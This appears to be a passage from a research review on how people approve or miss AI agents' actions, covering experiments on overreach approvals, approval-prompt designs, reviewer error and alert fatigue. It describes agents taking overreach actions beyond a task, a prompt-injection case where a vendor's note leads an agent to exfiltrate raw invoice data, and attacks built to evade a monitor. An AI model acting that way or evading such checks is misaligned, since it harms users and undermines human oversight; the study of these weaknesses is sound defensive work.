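After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people under per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). This means about 1.4 more overreach actions went unblocked per person in one short day. The gap between own rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high under all three arrangements, so the people who blocked more overreach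 were not just refusing everything.

Lax rules accounted for few of the overreach actions that ran. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Their rules blocked 31 of the 245 overreach actions outright and let 15 run without asking. The other 199 led to approval requests, and people approved 133 of them, so nine in ten of the overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval.

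Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have lost these people nothing. Yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask", and most of those 23 then approved each of the two actions. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they could not know in advance which requests would come up, but it protected them only if they then decided with some care.

### What people let through

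The approval rates for the seven overreach actions differ widely:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
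| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Under per-action approval, 12 of 34 people approved the $12 insurance, and the same number approved the permanent deletion, the reading of bank transactions and the reading of private messages. People weighing their potential losses would probably reject an irreversible deletion more often than a small purchase. The participants may have found the deletion more useful, but this group's approval rates give no evidence that they examined it more strictly.

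Some approvals in this table are not mistakes, so the share of approvals overstates the share of misses. This is clearest for the phone call, because a person can be glad that the assistant rang the airport even though the task did not require it.

Preference doesn't easily explain all the approvals, though. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle each of eight example situations, some of which matched later actions. People with their own rules received 56 requests for overreach actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own, and they approved 24 of them. Of the 35 people in this group, 17 approved at least one. Yan did not collect their reasons, but some may have changed their minds when they saw the actual case, and others may have clicked without much thought.

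### Fewer requests without better blocking

People who answered ten or eleven requests blocked less overreach than those who answered eighteen, the opposite of what should have happened if the number of requests were what makes people careless.

The approval rate among people who wrote their own rules is hard to compare directly with the rate under per-action approval, because they saw only the requests that their rules sent back to them. Someone firmly opposed to an assistant reading private messages would probably choose "never" and drop out of the count, leaving a more permissive group to answer the requests. Counting all 245 overreach actions, including those the rules settled automatically, removes this effect. Of these, 60% ran, compared with 40% under per-action approval, so the filtering explains only part of the difference in approval rates.

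It isn't known why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger. This would be a version of the shortcut "It has been checked earlier by someone else", except that they would be relying on their own earlier check. Yan's data fit this explanation but don't test it.

The comparison between automated review and per-action approval is cleaner because Yan randomly assigned people to the two arrangements and everyone decided on all seven overreach actions. The automated-review group had eight fewer requests to answer and approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the per-action group. This difference may be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer approvals to 14 points more, even when all the decisions are treated as independent, which overstates the precision. The data are therefore consistent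 with a small benefit from the shorter list, but not a large one.

Other features of automated review should also have helped people refuse. Yan told people in this group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so each question was a mild warning. Overreach made up seven in ten of the actions they were asked to approve, compared with seven in eighteen for the other group, but they blocked no more than that group did.

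The decision times initially seem to support the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Yan's measure is the total time each person spent on requests and on writing rules. It comes to around two minutes of a session of about eleven, so it evidently leaves out the instructions and questionnaires. Dividing it by the number of requests gives 7.9 seconds per request under per-action approval and 12.0 seconds under automated review. When people wrote their own rules, they spent a total of 3,414.6 seconds on 381 requests, or 9.0 seconds per request, and about half a minute per person writing the rules.

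The totals are compatible with people spending the same time on any given request under both arrangements. People with fewer requests averaged about 50% more time on each, but the model had removed eight easy ones, such as looking up the travel time to the airport or correcting a calendar entry. If people under per-action approval spent the same 120 seconds on the ten harder requests, they had 22 seconds left for the eight easy ones, or a little under 3 seconds each, which is plausible. If people with the shorter list did take longer over each overreach request, the extra time brought no visible improvement.

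These results count against the idea that volume alone explains careless approval, but only between 10 and 18 requests, where people have had little chance to tire. Turan's assumed fatigue curve, with a capacity of 25 requests, predicts no decline over so short a day. The more useful finding is that people who were fresh and had very few requests to answer still approved two in five overreach actions. Some of those approvals may not have been real misses, but sending people fewer requests would not have prevented the ones that were.

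After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people only for the own-rules group, and these late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. They did not produce the gap between that group and per-action approval, which is somewhat larger without them, at 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2). The lack of real stakes is harder to correct for. Participants received $10, and the assistant spent no real money and read no real messages. Someone who would hesitate over their own bank account may readily approve the same request in a scripted scenario. The three arrangements also differ in several ways at once, including when people decide and how broadly each decision applies, so the result can't be attributed to any one feature.

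Participants' self-reports did not reflect this difference. They reported high control under all three arrangements, and their ratings of effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably between the own-rules arrangement and the other two.

### Showing what an action would complete

Yan's participants could at least see from the description what an action would do, but reviewers often can't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the tool, and the file name looks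 normal, so only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second version added the exact details of the command. The third, a chronological log, added the user's original restriction and every earlier step. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them differently. It quoted the restriction at the top and stated in one place what the file was made from and where it would go, with links to the supporting steps. It gave no verdict, so the reviewer still had to compare the action's effect with the restriction.

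Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
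| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by about six points. The people who saw more were therefore better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, not just more likely to refuse.

The 55% for the conventional prompt is a poor measure of how diligent its users were. Two thirds of the unsafe requests were harmful only in light of earlier steps, which the prompt did not show. Reviewers who approved these requests were rubber-stamping them, but the prompt was at fault, because even a careful reading of it gave no grounds to refuse.

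Most of the improvement came from adding information. The log and the consequence view differ only in how they arrange the facts, and the evidence that arrangement helps is weaker. After adjustment, the consequence view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. It also saved about 5 seconds per decision, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. When violations depended on a chain of several files or steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each version. A single sentence may compress such a chain too much for the reader to follow.

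The better versions took more work. People took about twice as long with the consequence view as with the conventional prompt, and rated the workload more than 50% higher. At 300 requests a day, reviewing would take 2 hours and 46 minutes with the consequence view, at about 33 seconds per request, and 1 hour and 22 minutes with the conventional prompt.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. With the consequence view, people took 16.9 seconds longer than with the conventional prompt and caught 30.8 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. If one action in 200 is harmful, the rule from the previous section implies that the extra time is worthwhile when each harmful action would lose more than about three hours. For the log, the threshold is about five and a half hours. These estimates use median times and assume that people would detect a rare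 harmful request as often as they did when half of all requests were harmful, which is doubtful.

On the same assumptions, a reviewer with the consequence view would refuse about 28 legitimate requests for every harmful one they encountered, and a reviewer with the conventional prompt would refuse about 17. Reviewers who knew that most requests were legitimate would probably refuse fewer legitimate ones and miss more harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues note that an even split of benign and malicious requests is unlike real use, and call for studies that vary the proportion. They did not preregister their analysis, and the estimates are rough because each version had 20 participants.

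The consequence view shows reviewers only the consequences found by its monitor, the software that traces files, so it depends on that tracing being correct. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. A variant of the attacks designed to evade the monitor reduced its detection of history-dependent violations from 69 to 60 out of 80. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions on its own, using two small language models as agents. The number of malicious runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor did better than the volunteers did with any of the four prompts, but it was tested on different cases and had a complete and trustworthy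 record of the agent's actions.

### When the process looks reasonable

People can have access to an agent's history and still miss the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visited. They mostly judged finished results rather than single actions, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about approvals.

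In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, said this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. Magentic-UI also asks for approval before irreversible steps, and four participants wanted to be able to propose an alternative at that point, as well as accept or reject.

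In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues replaced the long list of steps with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text explaining the answer with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The researchers tested each summary on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

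Six of the twelve participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The steps were reasonable, but the agent had made an error in carrying out one of them. The detection rate was lowest with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently. Overreach actions pose a similar problem for reviewers.

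The third study built the specification into the full record of steps and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged two right and two wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

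People's average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted did rise, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They also took less time to reject a wrong answer (230 seconds instead of 271), but with so few people the interval for this difference includes zero. An organisation that judged the new display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success.

These participants spent about four minutes on each answer and could look things up in a browser, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. With the ordinary display, they spent almost as long on the errors they missed (252 seconds) as on those they caught. A person can spend several minutes checking the arithmetic without verifying that the prices came from the right page.

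The link between time and detection is stronger in programming tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in checking time was less than 5 minutes.

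In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But people who often handed multi-step tasks to an agent found no more defects than people who rarely did.

Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how those solutions had fared, they resolved 51% in the last three. Feedback and practice outweighed any effect of having done more reviewing in this study. Most reviewers of real approval requests don't get this feedback, because a bad approval often has no visible result for days, or ever.

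A smaller result suggests that vigilance may fade quickly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one in which the agent had visibly failed, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This pattern would be expected if participants were following a learned routine, with a surprise restoring their attention and a single uneventful success reducing it again. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

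### The missing experiment on volume

None of these studies deliberately varied how many requests a person answers. In Yan's study, the number ranged only from 10 to 18, as a side effect of the different arrangements. Hossain and colleagues included the position of each request in their statistical model but reported no estimate for its effect, and a series of 12 was probably too short to show one. Other tests of approval interfaces are on the same scale. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people completed nine tasks in 40 minutes. By contrast, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of problems that users reported with agents, describes people who turned on auto-approve to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

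No published experiment appears to have assigned people to answer either few or many approval requests over a long session and then compared which actions each group approved. Anthropic's study of paid testers comes closest, but testers who had answered more requests had generally also worked longer, so the study can't separate the two effects. It had no group that worked equally long hours but answered few requests.

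Models such as Turan's and the one in *Approve What, Exactly?* use assumed rates of fatigue where data are missing. Work on scheduling confirmations, such as *When Should Users Check?* (2025), starts from the time each step takes and the agent's accuracy.

One reason nobody has done the experiment may be its size. To keep harmful actions as rare as in real use, researchers can show each participant only one or two a day. With one planted action per person, they need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in blocking from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's study. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, they need almost 400 in each group. If each participant works a full day, that is close to 800 working days for one comparison.

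The studies above avoided this expense by making bad items common. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and four of the six programs in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were defective. Making bad items common gives many more observations per person, but participants also learn to expect them, which may keep them more alert than a reviewer who has seen only harmless requests for hours.

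*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes measurements that such an experiment could use. Researchers could track whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, whether review time fails to rise when the agent's actions become more complex, and whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. Software can record these at every request, so they would supplement planted errors with little extra effort, but they could also change because people have good reason to trust the agent.

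Without this experiment, nobody knows whether reviewers start to miss more after 20 requests or after 200, or whether the decline is gradual or sudden. It is also unclear whether a hundred requests spread over a day do as much harm as a hundred in one hour, and how much a break helps. An organisation that wants to cap each reviewer's load therefore has no published figure to start from.

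## Experiments and field records on alerts, warnings and rare faults

Psychologists, hospital researchers and browser makers have varied or recorded much of what the agent experiments leave out: how long a person keeps watch, how reliable the machine is, how rare the faults are, and how many alerts arrive. The people they studied were not supervising AI agents, so the results apply only partly to approvals. A radar operator looks for one kind of signal, while a reviewer of an agent's requests judges actions that range from listing files to deleting branches. The operator also loses little by raising a false alarm, but a reviewer who refuses a harmless request delays a task they want finished and may have to tell the agent what to do instead.

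### How long people can keep watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step.

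*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more gradually after that. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

People who detect fewer signals have not necessarily become less alert. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell signals from everything else from how readily they report one. The first of these, sensitivity, is

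d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If both shares fall together, d′ can stay the same, and the person has only become more reluctant to report. According to the chapter, this happened in a substantial number of vigilance experiments, perhaps because participants learned how rare the signals really were. Sensitivity itself fell mainly when signals were hard to make out, events came fast, or the task relied on memory.

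A reviewer reports a signal by refusing a request. Suppose one reviewer refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. A second reviewer with the same sensitivity who refuses only 2% of harmless requests catches just 36% of the harmful ones. In the earlier example of 300 requests a day, 1.5 of them harmful, the second reviewer makes about 54 fewer needless refusals and lets through about 0.7 more harmful actions. This difference can arise without any tiredness, and whether it is good or bad overall depends on the loss.

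The fall in blocking from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study could have happened because testers became less willing to refuse commands in general. If they refused 2% of harmless commands early on and 0.3% later, their sensitivity, or ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones, did not change. A real loss of sensitivity is also plausible, because reviewers have to remember what they asked for earlier to compare each action with it.

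People also detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. Mackworth's observers had to keep up with a moving pointer, but an agent waits for its answer, so reviewers can slow down if they can put up with idle agents.

Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse. Some think a monotonous watch bores people and their thoughts wander. Others think that telling signals from non-signals without a pause is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argued for the second view, partly because participants rate such tasks as demanding and feel more stressed after them. More recently, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supported the first view. The researchers had 60 people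 search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and examined how often their minds wandered.

Experiments with more complicated tasks have not settled the question. In one, participants watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal, which is consistent with the view that attention runs out. In other experiments, signals could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, and performance hardly declined over several hours, though participants missed signals throughout.

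The answer affects what an organisation should do about approvals. Reviewers need fewer dull requests if boredom is the problem, but shorter spells of reviewing if their effort runs out. Either view can explain why Mackworth's participants did better with shorter spells, breaks and feedback. The vigilance experiments are most relevant to someone who only watches agents. A developer who answers a request every few minutes while writing code is more likely to suffer from divided attention, because they are not watching continuously.

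### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the effect of divided attention in a simulated cockpit task. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the equipment, and they had to notice when the automation failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than the others. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

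Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency, a term that Hollnagel and Dekker later criticised as a folk model. Part of their criticism doesn't apply here, because the experiment uses the term for a measured outcome under stated conditions. But missed failures alone don't show whether participants checked less than they should have, since someone with two other tasks has good reason to look less often at a system that behaves steadily.

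In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Frequent users of agents had no advantage in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues either.

A developer who works on something else while an agent runs is in much the same position as the participants who had to fly and monitor the automation at once. Approval requests solve part of the problem because they put the action in front of the developer, whereas the participants had to remember to look at the automation. But the developer can still answer a request while thinking about their own code.

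An agent's reliability also depends on the kind of action. It may run tests flawlessly a hundred times and then misjudge what the user meant by "old branches". A reviewer who goes by the overall record could miss this difference, which a separate record for each kind of action would show. Separate records might also keep reviewers more alert where the agent is weak, since people in the cockpit task did better when they had seen reliability vary. This is a guess, because the cockpit experiment varied reliability over time and not by type of task.

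### When harmful actions are rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for a target object and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

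Other researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in many kinds of search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists trained radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards among the people affected. Prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The rate used in the earlier illustrations, one harmful action in 200, falls in that range.

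People may miss some rare targets because they get so used to pressing the key for "no target" that they press it before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections but used harder images that resembled X-rayed luggage, and people still missed rare targets. An undo button on approvals would help a reviewer who notices the problem a moment too late, but not one who never notices it.

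Slowing people down did not help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was to include short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. The bursts also produced more false alarms, so they seem to have made people more willing to report a target. If haste were the only cause of the low-prevalence effect, forcing slower responses should have worked, so the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off explains only part of the effect. A minimum viewing time for approval requests may therefore achieve less than its designers hope.

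*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for moving displays. It attributes the misses to how much it takes for an item to trigger a response rather than to how soon people give up. Incentives can offset some of the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. So a reviewer who knows that a deletion could be disastrous may still miss the one bad deletion among hundreds of good ones.

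If this carries over to approvals, reviewers would do worse in real use than in Hossain and colleagues' study, where half of the requests were malicious. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, detection fell from 93% to 70%, a shift of about 0.95 on the z scale. If Hossain and colleagues' volunteers became more reluctant to refuse by the same amount, with no change in sensitivity, they would approve about 60% of unsafe requests with the consequence view instead of 24%, and about 86% with the conventional prompt instead of 55%. With the consequence view, they would also refuse about 2% of legitimate requests instead of 14%, so the interruptions would bother them much less.

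This is a rough guide at best, since finding an object in a picture is a different task from working out what a command will do. People searching for a target in a laboratory usually know what it looks like, whereas an overreach action has no typical appearance. Still, Anthropic's testers each encountered one planted command, and they let through about 83% of these commands even early in a session, which is close to the estimate for the conventional prompt.

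### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and it records what they do next. Doctors override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, according to a 2006 review cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Many of these overrides are justified, for instance when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs together for years.

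These figures resemble the 93% of permission prompts that Claude Code users accept. But a drug alert warns doctors about a prescription they have just chosen, so they have normally given it some thought before overriding the alert. With an approval request, the agent chose the action, and a reviewer who accepts it unread may not have thought about it at all.

Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. The reminders are more informative because the acceptance rate for drug alerts had little room to fall.

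Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician saw the same reminder for the same patient again within the year.

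The finding on workload does not show whether clinicians check less when they are rushed. Ancker and colleagues measured workload in visits per year, which mostly reflects how much a clinician works at the organisation. A part-time doctor with few visits per year can still have a frantic afternoon, and they had no data on time pressure.

The effect of additional reminders is uncertain too, because the study compared different clinicians, not the same clinician on busier and quieter days. Clinicians who get more reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for this, but an odd result suggests that the adjustment was incomplete: with each additional drug alert per visit, clinicians were almost twice as likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take. Such a difference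 could also have exaggerated the harm done by extra reminders.

Overrides of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. Some may have stopped reading, but others had made up their minds the first time. An earlier study of warfarin alerts, which Ancker and colleagues cite, provides clearer evidence. Experts judged whether each override was appropriate, and the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

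Agents also repeat commands, and a developer who has approved the same test command thirty times has little reason to read it again. But unlike flu-vaccine reminders, which are the same every time, two deletion commands may differ only in the server name. A reviewer who treats near repeats as exact repeats makes the same mistake as one who reasons, "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y".

The timing of an alert also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A developer who returns to an agent for a result and finds an approval request instead is likely to react the same way.

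Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert over time. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and only one, for flu vaccinations, had an acceptance rate that peaked early and then fell. This was probably because, by later in the season, more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But in an earlier trial of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for research, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

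### Dialogs that people have learned to accept

Studies of security and consent dialogs offer stronger evidence that people get used to prompts. In 2012, after a user pressed "Download", Android phones listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 installing apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the observed group, excluding one person who had never installed an app without help, 4 of 24 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but did not look, and 10 did not know it existed.

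Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to look at it but had stopped. About nine in ten apps displayed one. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that asked for her location because so many did.

Reading the list would not have ensured that people understood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Those who said they had looked at permissions still got only 30% of the answers right, compared with 19% for the others. People reviewing an agent's actions can have just as much trouble understanding a long command.

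However, accepting Android permissions was more like setting a standing rule than approving a single action, because the user accepted in advance whatever the app might later do with its access. An AI agent's approval request shows a concrete action, which should be easier to judge, but users receive such requests far more often.

Reviewers may also have learned from other software to accept prompts by habit. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and button labels that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell inferred from this pattern that licence agreements, which people must accept to continue, had trained them to click. They did not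 measure how many such agreements each person had seen.

If they are right, developers have had years of practice with other dialogs before they see their first approval request. Cookie notices have since added to that practice. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that more than 60% of popular websites in Europe displayed them after new privacy rules took effect in 2018. A habit formed on other dialogs could be one reason Anthropic's testers blocked so few dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

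### Habituation over days and weeks

People's response to a warning can fade quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling with further viewings.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure participants' attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week and recovered only partly between days. A developer who answers similar prompts every working day might therefore start most mornings somewhat less attentive than the morning before.

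A weaker brain response to a familiar picture does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, since people may just need less effort to recognise it. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their mobile devices. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed.

Participants who received warnings whose appearance kept changing continued to heed them at a high rate. In the brain-scan experiment, the changes included a red background, an added symbol and a jiggling movement. Such changes give users no rest and no new reason to distrust the app, so the benefit suggests that people had stopped heeding the standard warnings because they had become habituated, rather than because they were tired or had learned to trust the apps.

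These results seem to conflict with those of Ancker and colleagues, who saw no general decline in acceptance after new reminders appeared. But they averaged acceptance over whole months, which would hide a drop at the second exposure. Their clinicians also already received thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have seemed no different from the rest.

Approval requests resemble the clinicians' reminders in that the text changes while the box around it stays the same. New text doesn't necessarily keep people from habituating to the box. Vance and colleagues describe two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that tested this. In the first, participants saw a dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. The second varied how often the dialog appeared, and more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed the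 change immediately to about a third. Research on agent approvals still lacks this sort of comparison, though participants in these experiments only had to notice different words, not work out whether an action was harmful.

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) concluded from five days of brain scans that single-session studies of habituation are a valid substitute for longer ones. The short agent experiments may therefore be able to reveal habituation, but the finding doesn't apply to tiredness, which needs a long day to build up.

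### Warnings that people heed

People heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in *Alice in Warningland*, all displayed by Firefox and Chrome to users who had agreed to share usage data. Malware warnings flag sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings flag sites that try to trick people into giving away information. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

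| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, whereas many certificate warnings come from harmless mistakes in site setup. In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed the malware and phishing warnings. An approval request for an ordinary action is more like a certificate warning, because usually nothing is wrong.

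Akhawe and Felt attribute much of the variation to how users experience a warning. The large gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings partly supports this, but it has other causes too. Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so the same behavior could produce different click-through rates. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but visited another nine times would click through one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome.

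Approval rates for agents have the same flaw. When a user sets a standing rule to allow an action, the product stops asking about requests the user would have approved anyway, so the approval rate among the remaining requests falls even if the user checks no more carefully. Approval rates are therefore not comparable between products with different rules for remembering decisions.

Requiring more clicks to bypass a warning did little to deter people. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two of the three clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they must. If so, an extra "Are you sure?" on an agent's request would take up the reviewer's time without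 making them think again.

People who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning also decided faster than people who turned back. Nearly half of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who turned back. The most common type of certificate error made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates caused 18% of the warnings, and users clicked through 57% of those and took longer to do it. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue from frequent warnings, but they acknowledge that expired certificates may also surprise users, because they usually appear on sites that worked before.

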